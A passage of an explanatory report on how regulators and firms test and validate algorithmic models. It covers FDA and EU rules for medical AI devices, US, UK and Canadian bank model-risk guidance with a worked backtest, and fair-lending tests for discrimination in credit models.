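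FDA review might not have caught the problem. Epic's own results looked respectable, and the problem was partly the definition of sepsis used to produce them. A reviewer would have had to question that definition or ask for results from hospitals that had not helped develop the model.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses several of these weaknesses. It recommends that companies keep test data separate from training data, justify the reference standard, and report results for relevant patient groups with confidence intervals. It also covers what companies should tell doctors about a device's performance and limits. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency is likely to question a company that departs from it.

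The American Medical Association broadly welcomed the draft and urged the FDA to finalise it, RAPS reported. Another group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after release without requiring it. The American College of Radiology supported the draft's aims and asked for more specific recommendations.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Until the FDA finalises it, companies have to prepare applications using recommendations that may still change.

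### Testing generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to test than software that gives a score. A sepsis model takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, while a medical chatbot accepts any question in any wording. The chatbot may also give different answers to the same question, and it can move from general information to specific advice during a conversation.

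Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that it did not appear to have done so, although in March the agency had given a patient-facing product from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, points to an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The disagreement may be about definitions. The FDA has used the term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and it is debatable whether a device qualifies if its language model only handles the conversation.

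On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Independence ranges from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Advice to use hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low on both measures, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. Innolitics notes that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice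 less directive.

The amount of evidence required would depend on the device's position on this grid. The company would begin with benchmark tests, which are standardised and don't involve patients. The paper lists ten areas for these tests, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses correctly and performing consistently for people with different accents or levels of literacy. The company would have to test the product as patients or doctors will encounter it, because testing only the underlying language model would leave out the instructions and safeguards built around it.

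A language model's training text may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. The FDA's paper acknowledges this problem. It would also require whoever grades the answers to be independent of both the company and the developer of the language model, even if the grader is itself a language model.

The second step is clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five methods:

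- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but staff do not see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a study that follows patients from the start, which may be a randomised trial

Many medical questions have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a "median clinician". The choice between them could decide whether a device passes. A chatbot that only matched the median clinician would do worse than about half of all clinicians, although it could still help someone who has no doctor to ask.

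In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the company monitored the device closely afterwards. It would also consider predetermined change control plans, under which it authorises specified updates in advance.

### What commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics strongly favours accepting more uncertainty in exchange for monitoring. It argues that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch unforeseen failures, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to such companies, so it has a stake in the outcome. Its argument also leaves out the risk to patients, since monitoring detects a failure only after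 the device has been used on them. Monitoring also requires someone to find out what happened to those patients, which the Epic case showed can be difficult even with complete hospital records.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would let data collected after release fill gaps in the initial evidence. The agency has said before that such data can do so, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious criticism is that the paper she criticizes does not explain how a company should write the specification that determines its pass marks. Without that specification, even a very large benchmark cannot establish that a device is good enough.

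The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports using the two axes as a guide to how much evidence a company needs, but opposes making them a new system of device classes. It warns that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to very different requirements. It would also rather test defined tasks than general "competency", a word that could imply the software has a doctor's all-round ability.

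The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a bad answer (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The Chamber objects to presuming that it is, and gives the example of an app that collects information for a later appointment. The two positions are compatible if the deciding factor is whether a qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it. An app that tells a patient to change their insulin dose tonight would then be in the higher-risk category.

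Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want responsibility for the safety and performance of these devices to fall on developers, who they say are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for faults in the product itself, but harder to apply when the hospital has tuned the model or chosen its threshold.

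The law is also in dispute. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued after an earlier FDA meeting that the agency already had sufficient powers over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. US states license doctors, and the FDA regulates the products they use. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers now question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

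Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Companies may wait a long time for answers. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. The agency aims to publish draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027.

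### Clinical evaluation in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of a device must carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned assessment of the evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The maker must keep the evaluation up to date for as long as the device is on sale. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body reviews the evaluation before the first sale. The EU has no central device regulator like the FDA and no direct equivalent of the 510(k).

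EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation of software into three parts. The maker of a sepsis alert would first show that the measurements the model uses have an established connection with sepsis. It would then show that the software calculates the score correctly and reliably from those measurements. Finally, it would show clinical performance, meaning that the score gives useful results for the intended patients in the intended setting. In Michigan, Epic's first model would probably have done well on the first two parts and badly on the third.

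In the EU, a maker can use clinical data from another company's device if the two are equivalent, but the conditions are stricter than those for a US predicate. The devices must match closely in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the maker needs sufficient access to the other device's data to prove it. Few companies would give a competitor that access to a proprietary algorithm.

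EU law also tends to place software in a higher class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, the second lowest of four. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. A sepsis alert would probably be Class IIb or III. But the regulation sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a randomised trial for most software, so the notified body must judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

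### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried working through these problems with companies before writing detailed rules. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, or supervised programme in which companies and regulators test products and possible rules together. Participants examine how to produce evidence for products that existing methods do not fit well.

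The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot. They included a language model from Philips that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report, which raises the question of how to score a paragraph when several wordings would be acceptable. Lenus Health contributed a model that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill, and Newton's Tree contributed a system that detects when a hospital's AI tools start performing worse. The MHRA announced a second group of seven technologies in October 2025.

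The Airlock lets the regulator find problems with a test before making it compulsory, and a company can learn that its evidence is inadequate before paying for a full study. Each round includes so few products that the results may not apply to the hundreds of others on the market. A company that takes part must still get its product through the ordinary approval process before selling it.

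## How banks validate their models

A US bank does not need a regulator's approval before using a model that predicts loan defaults to grant or refuse loans. The bank reviews the model itself, and supervisors examine how well it does so. From 2011, supervisors used SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. They kept most of the method but promised not to criticise banks for departing from it. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

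### What a validation involves

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued by the Federal Reserve and OCC in 2011, describes two sources of model risk. The model may contain a fundamental error, or people may use a sound model wrongly. For example, a bank risks misusing a default model if it builds the model on data from salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed. Misuse can also arise without any decision by the bank, if its customers or the economy change.

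Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose these variables and this method, what alternatives they tried, and whether the data resemble the bank's own borrowers. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If an extra $100 of annual income moved an applicant's predicted risk of default from 2% to 6%, the model would probably be unstable. The output of a model built from decision trees always jumps a little when an input crosses one of the model's thresholds, so validators have to judge how large a jump is acceptable.

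Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the model into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score, though agreement can mislead because both may rely on the same incomplete records. Staff also study overrides, cases in which a loan officer rejects the model's answer. If officers override the model often, or usually turn out to be right when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

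Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Its best-known form is backtesting, which uses data from a period that wasn't used to build the model and covers a span as long as the forecast. A bank that predicts default within a year therefore has to wait a year to check its predictions. The agencies told banks to track early signs of trouble in the meantime, such as a missed first payment on a loan, but not to treat them as a substitute. They also didn't accept a good score on held-back development data as a replacement for backtesting, since the US mortgage models described earlier would have passed that test before they failed.

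Under SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year. If a model had serious flaws, the bank was to keep it out of use, or run it only under tight limits, until the bank had fixed the flaws.

### Effective challenge

The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They said it requires incentives, competence and influence.

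When a bank validates a model that predicts loan defaults, a lack of incentive, expertise or authority can each undermine the review on its own. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has little incentive to find faults. One who has never worked with loans may check the statistics but miss that the bank has just relaxed its lending criteria. Another may find the problem but report it to a manager who has no power to delay the launch.

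The people who use a model are poor substitutes for independent validators because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out, users rarely question a result that favours them. A sales team paid by loan volume, for example, would be much slower to complain about a model that approved too many applicants than about one that refused too many.

SR 11-7 did not always require a separate validation department. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. Supervisors were to judge independence by outcomes, such as whether validators' findings had led the bank to change or restrict models. This approach is sensible, but independence is hard to verify from outside because an examiner who reads a validation report with no serious findings cannot easily tell whether the model was good or the validators were timid.

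### A backtest, worked through

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and gets 260.

If the borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results vary from the average by chance, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14. If the model is correct, the number of defaults should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. The actual number is 60 above the forecast, or 4.3 standard deviations. With a correct model, 260 or more defaults would occur by chance about once in 44,000 years, so the bank should conclude that the forecast is wrong.

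In a recession, borrowers tend to default together. One factory closure can put hundreds of them out of work, and falling house prices affect everyone who hoped to sell. If the defaults of any two borrowers have correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for n loans is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 10,000 loans and a ρ of just 0.001, the multiplier is about 11, and the standard deviation rises from 14 to 46. The same 60 extra defaults are now only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, and a correct model would miss by that much in roughly one year in ten.

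A bigger portfolio barely helps the bank test its model. With 100,000 loans and 2,600 defaults instead of the predicted 2,000, the gap would be nearly 14 standard deviations if defaults were independent, but only about 1.3 with the same small correlation. All the loans went through the same recession, so the data are closer to one observation of a bad year than to 100,000 independent observations of borrowers. The bank needs more years of data than a model introduced two years ago can provide.

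If the 2% was an average over good and bad years, a rate above 2% is expected in a recession year. If it was a forecast for this particular year, it was too low, but the error may have come from the economic outlook fed into the model rather than the model itself. The bank can check by rerunning the model with the actual unemployment rate. If the new prediction is close to 260, the outlook was probably at fault, but if it stays near 200, the model probably responds too weakly to unemployment or lacks some other factor.

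The bank can also compare regions where many people lost their jobs with regions where few did. If defaults exceeded the forecast by the same proportion in both, the recession is a poor explanation for the error. Without checks like these, a bank can blame the economy for any forecasting error, although the mortgage study by Rajan and colleagues showed that the economy may be only part of the explanation.

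The same uncertainty applies in good years, because a model that correctly predicts 200 defaults during a boom may still fail in a downturn. The 2011 guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when conditions are calm.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026, narrowing the definition of a model. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, limits the definition to "complex" methods and drops mathematical theories from the list. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind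 them. In 2011 the agencies had singled out spreadsheets made by individual users as particularly prone to model risk.

The default model is still covered because it is statistical and neither generative nor agentic. A short list of fixed rules under which the bank refuses anyone with two missed payments is probably not covered, although the bank can refuse just as many people by using it.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. SR 26-2 does not require larger banks to do so either.

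Several other expectations became looser. Banks generally validate a model before first use, but an "urgent business need" can now justify using it earlier, with extra controls. The agencies still expect effective challenge from people with expertise, independence and influence, but they now write that a validation's quality depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could read this as permission to put validators and developers under the same manager, although the agencies also ask banks to deal with conflicts of interest between the two groups.

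The new definition of model risk covers "adverse financial consequences", while the old one covered adverse consequences in general and mentioned damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had stopped examining banks for reputational risk in June 2025, according to a note on the cover letter to SR 11-7, its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Validation that focuses on the bank's own losses could miss the harm to applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. Fair-lending law requires banks to address part of that harm separately.

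The best-known change is the promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This mostly repeats an existing rule. The OCC's version, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, already barred examiners from issuing formal findings against a bank for failing to follow guidance. Under a footnote to SR 26-2, supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who discovers that a bank never backtested its default model can therefore no longer criticize the bank for the missing test alone. She has to show that the omission led to a violation of law or made the bank's lending unsafe.

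The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew several older documents, including the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

### Freedom, and what replaces the old expectations

Supporters of the change argue that for simple models and small banks, the work of meeting detailed expectations outweighs the benefit. The OCC (2026) said it aimed to reduce "unnecessary burden" and match examinations to risk. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) quotes the OCC's head telling Congress that new technology such as AI should be available to every bank that wants it, not only to "a privileged few". Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, has called for lighter regulation of low-risk AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). The argument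 is strong for models that have little effect. For example, fully validating a tool that forecasts how many staff a branch needs would occupy specialists who could be testing the model that predicts loan defaults.

*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, offers a separate argument for leaving generative AI out of the guidance. It contends that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment. The article supports removing that framework but objects that the agencies did not replace it, even though examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems.

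The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks must deal with the risks even though regulators may find it impractical to write definitive guidance while the technology changes so quickly. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank can therefore have to satisfy examiners without written guidance on what they expect.

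Banks may come to treat the guidance in SR 26-2 much like an obligation, despite its disclaimers. This happened with SR 11-7, which its issuers had also presented as advice. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

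Others fear that supervisors will do too little. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. She was concerned that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. A well-run bank will probably keep validating its default model, because bad lending costs it money. The greater danger is a bank whose managers are making good profits from a flawed model and do not want to hear about its flaws. Effective challenge is meant for banks like this, but examiners now have less to cite when it is missing.

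In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. Such a request would let banks, vendors and critics submit public evidence on which tests work. Meanwhile, the OCC has written its own document for examiners.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

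On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examining how national banks use AI. The OCC took the term "superintelligence" from a presidential executive order and uses it to mean AI in general, including today's ordinary systems, plus its "promise" and "potential". Most writing about AI uses the word for a system far more capable than any human. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, which a person then reviewed and approved.

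The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components each appear under two pillars. The table adds an example for each one, based on an AI agent that collects a loan applicant's documents, checks them and releases the money once the bank has approved the loan.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the loan agent |
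|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it release money, or only prepare the payment? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it pays the wrong person? |
| Control | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which payments need a person's approval? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for its mistakes? |
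| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank stop it and still pay out loans? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who outside the project has tried to make it fail? |

The OCC judges a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which can exclude a system from its definition of a model just because the system is simple.

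Examiners also get an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank could weigh, including whether it can reverse the system's decision, how much the decision affects customers, what the system has permission to do and whether anyone can explain its output. The loan agent would rank high on most of these if it could send money by itself, but much lower if it only assembled a file for a loan officer.

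Banks may test a model more, and use more independent testers, when its use is more important. Morrison Foerster explain that some model risk principles may still be useful, but that banks may adapt them for systems that give varying answers or that an outside company keeps updating. Banks may monitor rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. For example, an agent could handle 99.9% of payments correctly and still send one very large transfer to a criminal.

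The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output before the bank acts on it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Approving each payment is safer, but it becomes a formality if one employee has to approve thousands a day.

All this is advice to examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they are not expected to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not set a separate limit on the AI risk it will accept. The wording is correspondingly soft. The sentence stating that a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure does not specify which controls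 would be too weak.

Banks will study the guidance closely. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically follow such guidance even though it is not legally binding. They have good reason to prepare answers to all sixteen sets of questions that examiners may ask. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, had argued in September that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

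### The state examiners' playbook

The OCC supervises only national banks and a few other institutions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small, usually alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. On 16 September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released its own resource for examining AI. It gives state examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

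The playbook also covers financial companies that hold a state licence but are not banks, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. An online lender can use the same kind of default model as a national bank without being examined by the OCC. The playbook therefore applies to lenders that the federal documents do not cover, as well as to many banks far below the $30 billion mark. Like the OCC's framework, it is optional for examiners, so two states could examine the same model quite differently.

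### Britain and Canada

Regulators in Britain and Canada have moved towards broader coverage. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and steps to limit model risk. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

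| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Main scope | Banks above $30 billion | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind |
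| AI | Covered, except generative and agentic AI | Covered if it meets the general definition | Named in the definition |
| Status | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectations, with self-assessment and plans to fix gaps | Supervisory expectations, scaled to risk |

The differences in the output row affect which systems count as models. A language model that summarizes a loan application produces text rather than an estimate, so it would fall outside the American definition even if the agencies had not excluded generative AI by name. The British and Canadian definitions are wide enough to include it. UK banks are also expected to consider applying relevant controls to important rule-based systems that do not count as models.

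Smaller British banks often fall outside SS1/23 because they use standard formulas to calculate their capital. E-23 has the widest scope of the three, but no supervisor has yet enforced it. SS1/23 and E-23 both set higher expectations for banks than SR 26-2 does, but neither provides a test for deciding whether a language model is sound. An international bank could reasonably build one validation process to the Canadian standard and use it everywhere. It would then do more than US supervisors ask, but would not have to explain to its Canadian supervisor why it had left the same tool untested in the US.

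### Why a vendor's general-purpose model is hard to validate

Banks have long bought models from outside companies, and supervisors have always expected them to validate those models too. SR 11-7 called on banks to obtain the vendor's development evidence and test results, find out what data the vendor had used, and monitor the model against their own outcomes. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. It also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business. SR 26-2 retains most of these ideas as sound practice.

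The approach works for a purchased credit score because the score has one purpose, the bank can test it on thousands of past loans, and within a year or two the bank learns which borrowers defaulted. A general-purpose language model lacks most of these advantages. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of validating a vendor's language model. Validators judge a design against its purpose, but the vendor built the model to answer almost anything, so they have no specific purpose to judge it against. The bank usually cannot inspect the training data either, so it cannot check whether the data represent its customers.

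Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened, but if a language model summarises an applicant's business plan, no later event proves the summary right. The loan may default because the business failed, even if the summary was accurate. Two experienced loan officers may also disagree about what a good summary would have included.

To monitor a model, a bank needs to know when it has changed, but a vendor may update a language model several times a year or retire the version the bank tested. Language models are also harder to test by varying the inputs. A bank can raise an applicant's income step by step and plot the results, but it has no comparable scale for the ways of phrasing a request.

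A bank can make more progress by validating one use of the language model at a time. For example, it might use the model only to read an applicant's income from a payslip and pass that figure to a second model that predicts default. Staff can read 1,000 payslips themselves and count the language model's errors, paying particular attention to unusual formats and handwritten corrections. They can specify a fixed version of the model in the contract if the vendor allows it, repeat the test after each update, and have a person read unclear payslips. They can also measure how a misread income changes the predicted risk of default.

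SR 26-2 covers the default model in this example but not the language model that supplies its income figure. However, it counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a validator testing the default calculation has reason to test the income figure too, rather than accepting it unchecked.

Testing each use of a model also leaves the risk of errors shared across banks, which no single bank can eliminate. Several thousand US banks may come to rely on a handful of general-purpose models, and an error in one of them would reach many lenders at once. The guidance calls for each bank to consider how its own models depend on common data and assumptions, but not for anyone to add up that dependence across banks. If a bank compared its vendor's model with a competitor's, the two could agree closely because both had learned the same mistake.

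## Testing credit decisions for discrimination and explaining refusals

A bank can validate a model that predicts loan defaults and still, by using it, reject far more applicants of one race than of another. US law addresses such disparities separately from model validation, mainly through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision. Under a federal rule that took effect in July 2026, a policy's unintended effects no longer count as discrimination under the Act.

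### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, age or income from public assistance. A lender commits disparate treatment if it feeds race into its default model or deliberately uses a stand-in for race, such as a ZIP code.

Disparate impact means that a policy which looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Nobody has to have intended the result. The US Supreme Court first accepted this theory in 1971, in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

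*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) applies the three steps of a disparate-impact case to credit models. First, the applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can then defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, for example by predicting default reasonably well. The applicant can still win by pointing to another model that would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Such alternatives are easier to find with machine learning because developers can train many different models of similar accuracy on the same data.

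### The adverse impact ratio

Lenders often measure gaps in approval rates with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a bank approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.70.

A ratio below 0.8 customarily prompts a closer look. The figure comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, and New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools uses a similar ratio. Regulators have never given banks a threshold for lending. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on discrimination in lending, and found that firms set their own measures and thresholds.

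A ratio of 0.70 does not prove that the bank broke the law. The gap might reflect chance or real differences in credit risk, such as more recent missed payments in one group. With only 50 applicants in each group, the bank would have approved 21 people in one and 30 in the other, and a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the model treated the groups identically. With 5,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the same ratio.

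A ratio above 0.8 does not prove fairness either. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 98% of another has a ratio of 0.92 but refuses people in the first group five times as often. Averaging over several products can also hide an important gap.

Some lenders therefore also look at defaults. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the group's past rates. If the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the historical gap, the institution treats the model as low-risk. This check is limited because the institution knows the default rates only of people it lent to, and its earlier lending decisions may have been unfair.

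Another test compares the profit on loans to different groups, because a lender biased against a group will demand more from it than its risk justifies. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applied this test to loans from a large US online platform. Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women, which suggests that the pricing favoured Black borrowers and men. The lender could correct the error by adding race and gender to its risk model, but that would violate fair-lending law. The profit test covers only people who get loans, so a lender could appear to favour a group on this test and still have a low approval ratio for it.

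### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about search for alternatives with a "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, record the change in accuracy and in the gap between groups, and repeat this for every input. If, for example, removing the applicant's college raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.78 and barely changes accuracy, the bank has a plausible alternative. A few lenders go further and build thousands of candidate models, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

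Executives usually decide how much model performance to give up in order to reduce discrimination, and many will accept almost no loss. One interviewee had dealt with modellers who called a change of 0.000001 in the AUROC meaningful. Another pointed out that banks may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce discrimination.

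Experiments suggest that searching for a less discriminatory model can take little computation. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained standard models thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages, changing only random elements of the training. The gap between groups often varied by about 20% across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. They also devised a stopping rule that calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training one more model. A lender could use this rule to show a court that it had searched long enough.

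These results may overstate how well the method works, as Hays and colleagues acknowledge. They trained models on samples of 3,000 records, while a bank may have millions. Models trained on more data tend to resemble one another more, so a bank would probably find less variation to exploit.

A model's gap can also be small on one dataset by chance and larger on another. To test for this, Laufer and colleagues chose the model with the smallest gap out of 100 on one set of records, then measured its gap on another set. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen model's gap was still smaller than the average candidate's for every type of model, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Predictive performance rose slightly for random forests, which average many decision trees, but fell by nearly 2 points for logistic regression, a simpler statistical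 method.

On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a small initial gap, the search produced no statistically significant improvement. The chosen model was the best of the 100 on new data only about 1% of the time, as often as a random pick would be. Even on Adult, the search often failed to select the model that later had the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a lender merely because it considered and rejected a model that proved less discriminatory.

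The same problem affects applicants who sue. An expert who already knows the outcomes can memorise them to construct a rule that predicts every past default correctly and has no gap between groups on a second set of records. No bank could use such a rule on new customers, so a court has to judge whether a proposed alternative is a reasonable model as well as whether its scores are better.

### Testing for race without recording it

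To calculate any of these figures by race, a lender must know its applicants' race. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to collect this information. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking for it on other consumer loans.

Lenders commonly estimate an applicant's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For example, if 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. If a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 3, an estimated probability of 67%. The method can be useful for large groups even though it is often wrong about individuals.

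Mislabeling applicants' race tends to make a real difference in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If 30% of the people it labels Black are actually white, and 10% of those it labels white are actually Black, the measured approval rates become 47.4% and 58.2%. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the bank passes the customary threshold of 0.80.

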